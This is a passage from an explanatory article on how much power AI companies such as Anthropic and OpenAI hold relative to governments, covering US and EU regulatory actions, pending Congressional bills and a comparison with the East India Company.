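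Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could do every job, the market for AI would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would gain social and political power as well as profit. The political analyst Ian Bremmer argues that technology companies already exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. So far, though, OpenAI and Anthropic earn far less than a large state collects. Together they were earning a little over $100 billion a year in July 2026, while the Yale estimate implies that the US government would collect about $6.5 trillion in 2030 without the extra growth from AI.

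A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in late 2025 and early 2026, over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, showed that each had some power over the other. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a serious penalty for a supplier, yet American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran at the time. By contrast, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies.

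Governments have become more assertive since then. The US government has temporarily restricted Anthropic's models and limited the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. It has also begun to use consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of that law.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine would equal about 11 days' revenue, so the power to keep a model off the European market is probably the greater threat. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks.

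The US Congress has been slower. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and most measures in one would take 18 months to start. Leading developers have released several generations of models in less time.

AI companies are easier for a large state to control than the East India Company was. They have no army or territory, and their data centres need electricity, permits and imported chips. If they broke the law, a government could seize the data centres or cut off their power. But the East India Company had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years, whereas lawmakers face no such deadline to reconsider what an AI company may do.

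Smaller states have much less control, because the companies' staff and computers are usually abroad. Segal warns that a company could cut off a weaker state's access to data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. The European Union can threaten to close a market of about 450 million people, but a small country that bans a leading model may hurt its own businesses more than the developer.
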